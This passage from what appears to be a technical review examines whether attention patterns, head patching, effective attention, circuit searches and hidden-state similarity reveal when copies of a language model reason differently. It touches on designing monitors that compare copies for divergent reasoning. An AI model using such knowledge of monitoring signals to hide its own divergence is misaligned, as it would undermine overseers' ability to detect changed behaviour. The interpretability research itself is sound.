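Blocking this attention in 58 of the largest model's 1,152 heads moved the model's internal state most of the way to thinking mode. It also closed 72% of the gap between the two modes' next-token predictions, excluding the first token of the response. This part of the experiment directly tests the causal effect of attention patterns, because the researchers changed only the attention weights.

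Finally, they tested whether reinforcement learning had worked through the same heads. While the original model read a response in non-thinking mode, they replaced the output of one head with the output of the same head in the trained model, then measured how much of the trained model's shift this produced:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\alpha\ \text{of the original model with one head replaced}}{\alpha\ \text{of the trained model}}$$

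They repeated this for every head in the first three-quarters of the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, head 19 of layer 18 produced 44% of the shift by itself. The same head produced 37% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and head 13 of layer 19 produced 54% in the smallest. The researchers ranked the heads on 30 responses and confirmed the largest effects on 60 others. In every model, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the block, where chance would put 0.1 of them. (The effects of different heads don't add up, and some heads moved the state the other way.)

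The 8- and 4-billion-parameter results may not be independent. Two of the top three heads have the same layer and head number in both models, which would be very unlikely if the models shared no training history.

In the largest model, head 23 of layer 4 gave the block 64% of its attention, while head 19 of layer 18 gave it 25%. Choosing by the amount of attention alone would have favored head 23, but it was not among the three heads with the largest patching effects.

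The link to accuracy comes from another experiment, run only on the largest model. The researchers identified the eight directions in each layer's internal state that best separated the two modes. As the trained model generated its answers, they replaced its state along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain from training. The reverse replacement raised the original model's accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0%. Replacing eight random directions had little effect, while replacing the eight along which the state varied most removed 22% of the gain.

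Together, these results make a good case that training changed how the model reasons partly by weakening the effect of the empty block. However, the head experiments measured movement of the internal state rather than accuracy, and the accuracy experiment replaced part of the whole state, to which MLPs also contribute. None of the experiments patched the important heads alone and counted correct answers.

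The other gap, which matters more for comparing copies, is that Zhu and colleagues measured attention to the block only in the original models. Patching a head's output replaces both its attention pattern and the values it moves, so it can't show which of these training changed. Training could have made head 19 attend less to the block, which a comparison of patterns would detect, or changed only the information the head takes from the block, which it would miss. Measuring the head's attention in both models would show which happened.

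### Depth or individual heads

These studies don't support a general rule about which layers reveal divergent reasoning. The most consistent finding is that further training changes attention least in the earliest layers. Early layers can still matter, though, as repairing the 4-bit Llama copy showed. Late layers stood out in one model family but not another.

The middle layers are better candidates for carrying information about reasoning. The most influential heads in the thinking-leakage study were all between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, although the search could not find heads beyond 75%. But middle layers also vary most when a model is retrained from different seeds, so a large difference there may be harmless. A difference also may not have begun in the layer where it appears. Zhu and colleagues found that over 99% of the movement towards thinking mode came from original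 weights responding to altered inputs.

A few causally tested heads are likely to be more useful than any layer average. If training reduced head 19 of layer 18's attention to the empty block from 25% to zero, the average over the layer's 32 heads would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, and the average over the whole model by 0.02. Choosing heads in advance also avoids searching noisy differences across all 1,152 heads for the largest. Heads should be chosen using patching or ablation, because those whose patterns seem to fit a task can fail ablation tests.

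Such heads would reveal only the kind of divergence used to find them. A head that responds to an empty reasoning block may be irrelevant when two copies disagree about a meeting date, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* found different heads even when the same evidence was presented in a different order. A monitor would need a separate set of heads for each kind of failure, and would have to compare both their attention patterns and their outputs. The same sets could work for quantised and fine-tuned copies, although further training may change what a head does. A copy retrained from another seed would need a new search.

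## Whether the same output or attention means the same computation

A head's output depends on its values as well as its attention pattern. Treating each value as a single number shows what this means for comparing copies. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is

$$0.1\times1 + 0.8\times2 + 0.1\times3 = 2$$

If the same head in a second copy has the same attention weights but values of 1, 5 and 3, its output is 4.4. The two heads pass on different information even though their attention patterns match.

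Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 small that have similar attention patterns but opposite effects on the output. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Three heads in the late layers attend strongly to "Mary" and raise its score. Two others lower its score but also attend to "Mary", so a comparison of attention patterns would group all five together.

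Different weights can also give the same output. With the original values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) again give 2. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.28 bits and their cosine similarity is 0.49, but later parts of the model couldn't use this head's output to tell them apart. The weights $(0.1+t,\ 0.8-2t,\ 0.1+t)$ give 2 for every $t$ from −0.1 to 0.4. At $t = -0.1$ all the attention is on the middle token, and at $t = 0.4$ it is split equally between the two outer tokens, so these two patterns don't overlap.

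Some outputs are possible with only one attention pattern. An output of 3, for example, requires all the attention to be on the third token, because the other values are smaller.

### When alternative patterns exist

In a real head, each value is a vector of $d_v$ numbers. Let $e_j$ be the change in the weight on token $j$. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_j e_j v_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j e_j = 0$$

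These are $d_v+1$ equations with one unknown for each visible token. When more than $d_v+1$ tokens are visible, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of changes solve the equations. In GPT-2 small, each value vector has 64 numbers, so for the first 65 rows of a pattern, normally no other weights give the same output. In row 500, the weights can change in at least 435 independent directions without affecting the output.

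The new weights must also not be negative. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that valid alternatives generally still exist, because the softmax gives every token at least a little weight and a small enough change therefore keeps all the weights positive. The largest possible step in a given direction is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\,e_j<0} \frac{a_j}{|e_j|}$$

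where $a_j$ is the current weight on token $j$. If the change has to take weight from a token that has almost none, the step is tiny. The proof therefore guarantees that alternatives exist, but they may be very close to the original pattern.

Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of an attention pattern that the values cancel out, to find out how much of the pattern affects the output. They compared the remainder, which they called "effective attention", with ordinary attention in BERT, using Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts got longer. Ordinary attention to the separator token peaked in the middle layers, but effective attention to it did not. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the attention to sinks contributes little to a head's output.

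Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that Brunner and colleagues' proof covered only the second half of the calculation, which weights would give the same output, and not whether queries and keys could produce those weights. The length of the key vectors limits which complete tables of scores a head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that alternative scores still exist before the softmax, but that whether alternative final weights exist depends heavily on the key length. They concluded that attention is more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had claimed but not guaranteed to be unique.

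Effective attention weights can also be negative. JSD compares probability distributions, so it can't be applied to rows with negative weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, "efficient" attention, that makes the weights unique and keeps each row a probability distribution.

None of this shows that real copies differ in ways that leave their outputs unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, unlike the training of the adversaries in the 2019 debate, does not specifically favor changes in attention that the values cancel out.

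The algebra does suggest a better comparison. If a head has pattern $A$ and values $V$ in one copy and $A'$ and $V'$ in the other, the difference between their weighted sums is exactly

$$A'V' - AV = \underbrace{(A'-A)\,V}_{\text{different weights}} + \underbrace{A'\,(V'-V)}_{\text{different values}}$$

The first part excludes changes in attention that don't affect the output, and the second includes changes that a comparison of patterns would miss. For quantised and fine-tuned copies, whose heads have known counterparts, researchers could calculate both parts from one teacher-forced run of each copy.

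### Why a head attended to a token

Two copies can also attend to the same token for different reasons. Kamath and colleagues developed a method for finding those reasons because their earlier maps of a model's computation had treated attention patterns as fixed. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break the residual stream into recognisable features, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The attention score between two positions then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

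$$\text{score} = \sum_{f,g} q_f\,k_g\;u_f^\top W_{QK}\,u_g + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $q_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the attending position, $k_g$ is the strength of feature $g$ at the position it attends to, $u_f$ and $u_g$ are the features' directions in the residual stream, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

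In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a text that mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and then had to continue "Aunt Mary". Its heads attended to "Sue" for at least two independent reasons: "Sue" had followed "Mary" earlier, and it was part of an aunt's name. If one copy relied only on the first reason and another only on the second, their attention patterns could be the same on this prompt. The patterns would differ on a text that also mentioned a neighbour called Mary Ann, because only the second copy would favour "Sue" over "Ann". Prompts that separate the possible reasons could therefore reveal a difference that doesn't appear on the first prompt.

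Sometimes the most important reasoning happens before an attention head attends to the answer. When Haiku was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, its heads attended to 1945 because the model had already marked that option with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing the feature on 1945 and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. But the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because some of the inputs were in the part of the residual stream that their features didn't capture. Two copies that both attend to the right option may still have identified it in different ways.

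The experiments also showed why a large change in one head may not matter. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of all heads to change the answer. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer compensates. If so, two copies could differ clearly in several heads and still get the same information to the end of the prompt.

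The method explains individual attention scores better than complete attention patterns. A token's weight depends on its own score and on the scores of all the competing tokens, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for the competing tokens' influence by hand.

### Equal accuracy with different numbers of heads

Matching outputs also don't show that two networks perform the same computation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two networks of four units. One has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but at a chosen delay they have exactly the same probability of each output for every input, so no number of input–output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

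He and colleagues then tested language models on the name task that Wang and colleagues studied. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained from different seeds. All six ranked the right name above the other name on 98.9–99.8% of prompts.

To find which heads carried the answer, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in the repeated name. In one prompt John gives the drink, so the answer is Mary, and in the other Mary gives it, so the answer is John. They ran the first prompt but replaced the outputs of selected heads at the last token with those heads' outputs from the second prompt. If the model then preferred John, those heads had carried enough information to determine the answer. They tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads in each model on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each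 of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads.

To reach a 90% success rate, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the Stanford models needed two, and exactly one pair in each was enough. To reach 95%, even models that differed only in their seed needed different numbers of heads, either two or three.

Needing different numbers of heads isn't enough to conclude that the models reason differently. A pair of heads that succeeds 89.9% of the time fails the 90% test, though it is practically as good as a pair that passes with 90.1%. During the second half of one model's training, the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back again, while the model's accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. The experiment also replaced outputs only at the last token, so the models could have used the same method to work out which name was repeated and then spread the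 answer over different numbers of heads.

The study is more convincing on how carefully researchers need to measure such circuits. Suppose a claim about the number of heads is false because the best set falls half a percentage point short of the threshold. When He and colleagues read the answer directly off results from 100 prompts, they accepted such claims 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they still accepted 16%. A causal test of two copies therefore also needs an estimate of how much its results vary from noise alone.

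### Three models and one name task

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found much larger differences on the name task between three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. All three scored the right name above the repeated one on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu then chose groups of heads by where they attended and replaced their outputs with an average to remove the information they carried. The table shows how much this changed the share of prompts on which the right name was the most likely next token.

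| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Removing the previous-token heads nearly stopped Pythia from solving the task but improved the other two models' performance. The loss in Pythia doesn't seem to come from general damage, because removing the same heads didn't affect its ability to complete a range of years with a later year.

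Removing the heads that attend to the right name raised Pythia's accuracy by 7 points. This is not reliable evidence that the heads were harmful, since removing random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The heads did help when the heads that attend to the repeated name were also missing. Removing only the repeated-name heads left accuracy at about 57%, but removing both groups lowered it to 37.6%, and the model then scored the wrong name slightly higher on average. Wang and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name only after researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

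The choice of measure can also hide an effect. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name hardly changed accuracy, but the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 logits to 0.95. OLMoE's accuracy was low to begin with because the most likely next token was neither name on about 41% of prompts.

Another of Xu's tasks shows that attention to the right word can be a misleading guide to what a head contributes. The prompts say where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia, removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Those heads gave the right city only 1.2–1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, and four of the five were sink heads, which attend mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded sink heads and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.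 In OLMo, however, removing heads selected in this way had almost no effect, because sink heads performed much of the computation. A comparison of copies that leaves out every head with a strong sink could therefore miss the heads that matter.

These results show that three models can give the same answer while depending on different kinds of attention. But the models differ in training data or architecture, so they aren't copies. Xu also tested only one training run of each, and another Pythia trained from a different seed might depend on different heads.

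### Why the GPT-2 results disagree

Xu also reports that "GPT-2 small" can't do the name task. It ranked the right name first on only 13% of prompts and preferred it to the other name on 57%, barely better than chance. But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and He and colleagues also found nearly perfect performance.

Part of the gap comes from the measures. The right name counts towards the 13% only if it is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, including words such as "the", whereas it counts towards the 99.3% if it is more probable than the other name. Even OpenAI's model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

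That still leaves 57% against about 99% on the same measure, probably because Xu used a different model. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists its 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as built with the nanoGPT code and trained on FineWeb-10B, a collection of web text. That model has the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but different weights. Its size can't be the obstacle, because all five Stanford models have the same architecture and solve the task. Two models with the same name and architecture can have very different abilities.

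### Six seeds and a secret code

In the companion paper, Xu also trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model, each from a different seed, on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model had to recall later. In one copy, the attention pattern did identify the heads that performed the task. Four heads in the first layer attended to the code much more than the other heads in that layer did, and removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 85%.

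In a second copy, the important heads included four in the last two layers. Removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing the same-numbered heads from the first copy had no effect. This is better evidence for different mechanisms than a difference in attention patterns alone, although the second copy was much less accurate when Xu tested it.

Xu also removed the four first-layer heads in the second copy that had the same numbers as the first copy's four, and accuracy fell to 25%. Xu concluded that the same four heads matter in both copies. That would be a strange coincidence, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary in separately trained copies. Xu didn't report removing four other first-layer heads from the second copy, so removing any four might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

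The second copy did better on harder versions of the task, with longer gaps and distracting words, reaching 66% against the first copy's 33%. Xu suggests the second copy's broader circuit generalises better. Two copies are too few to show this, but a difference in mechanism would matter if it led copies that perform alike on ordinary prompts to perform differently on difficult ones.

### Different circuits with the same function

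Circuits can also differ merely because of how researchers search for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They searched for the circuit with ACDC, an automated method that removes connections between components if they have little effect on the output. Three searches for each of five sets of tokens in each model produced 75 circuits.

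The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but further tests suggested that the models copied both kinds of token the same way. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other sets of tokens, connections found for only one set also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common tokens and found that the states were interchangeable.

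Repeated searches on the same set of tokens also found different connections. A model often has several routes that can do the same job, and small differences in the data can determine which ones the search keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue told the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. The tests they were checking then found differences in both structure and function.

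This is a good reason not to treat every structural difference as divergent reasoning, but the study has limits. It compared circuits for different inputs within the same model, and copying is a simple task. Its circuits consist of whole components, so it could have missed differences in what a head does at particular positions. The main test could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

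Redundant routes also don't explain away the results for the name task. He and colleagues tested every combination in a fixed group of heads, so their counts don't depend on which route a search kept. The largest difference Xu found came from removing a whole type of head, which lowered one model's accuracy by 82 points and raised the accuracy of the other two. Redundancy may explain why some removals did no harm, but the models still depend on different parts.

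Researchers could use the same approach to separate real differences from search noise in quantised and fine-tuned copies. They could search for a circuit several times in each copy, keep the connections that appear in most searches, and test whether the connections from one copy are enough for the other to do the task. If they are, the copies probably share a mechanism, even if single searches gave different circuits. The test should keep only the selected connections, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component could make a circuit look up to 85 points more accurate.

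### Similar internal states and different answers

The reverse error is to treat similar internal states as evidence of similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the hidden states of 14 models from eight families at the last token of the prompt, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average similarity between two models' hidden states, measured by CKA, was 0.906 when they gave the same answer and 0.951 when they gave different answers.

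The two groups contain different problems, so the figures don't show that disagreement makes models more alike. Models disagree more often on hard problems, and hard problems seem to produce more similar states whatever the models answer. CKA was 0.959 when both models were wrong and 0.897 when both were right. CKA can also be too high when there are few examples, and the number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models. A better test would be to compare many pairs of models on the same problems and see whether the pairs with more similar states agree more often.

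The link with difficulty also depends on the subject. Over all four subjects, CKA was 0.897 on problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are fewer ways to solve a maths problem, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They report how same and different answers compare only for all subjects together, so that result may not hold for mathematics.

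The study offers only indirect evidence about copies, since it compared different models and used hidden states instead of attention patterns. But in one of its controls, untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity can therefore come from the architecture, which copies of one model always share.

Usama and Chang also measured how evenly six of the models spread their attention. Attention was more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. They propose that diffuse attention mixes information from the whole prompt similarly in every model, which would make the hidden states more alike. They didn't alter attention to test this. Two nearly even attention patterns are always similar, so if the same holds for copies, two copies could have their most similar attention on the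 prompts where neither has found a way to the answer.

### Latent thoughts that two models use differently

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* provides a closer comparison. Its models all started from GPT-2 small, were trained further in different ways, and carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words. One training method, Coconut, gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts, each of which feeds into the next. A control went through the same course of training but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts.

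Earlier researchers had examined Coconut on a task that involves following links between concepts. After each thought, the model seemed to consider several possible routes and then narrow them down, which looked like a step-by-step search. The control showed the same pattern even though it had no chain of thoughts to search with. The two were also about equally accurate, at 98.0% and 95.4%. Neither the pattern nor the accuracy showed that only one of them had the supposed mechanism.

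Removing the thoughts showed that Coconut didn't need them for this task anyway, since its accuracy only went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic problems, the result depended on the model:

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI, another recipe for latent thoughts | 41.8% | 25.6% |
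| Control without a chain of thoughts | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The two versions of Coconut had fairly similar accuracy with their thoughts, but removing the thoughts lowered one version's accuracy by 28 points and raised the other's by 8. Closely related models can therefore perform about equally well while depending on their thoughts to very different degrees.

Even so, the second version still used its thoughts. When the researchers gave it a corrupted prompt and restored only the thoughts from the original prompt, its output moved strongly back towards the original answer. This version probably improved because mixing the training stages had given it practice at writing out its steps, so it could switch to that method when the thoughts were missing. Removal shows whether a copy can manage without a component, while patching shows whether the component influences the answer when it is present,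 so two copies can match on one test and differ on the other.
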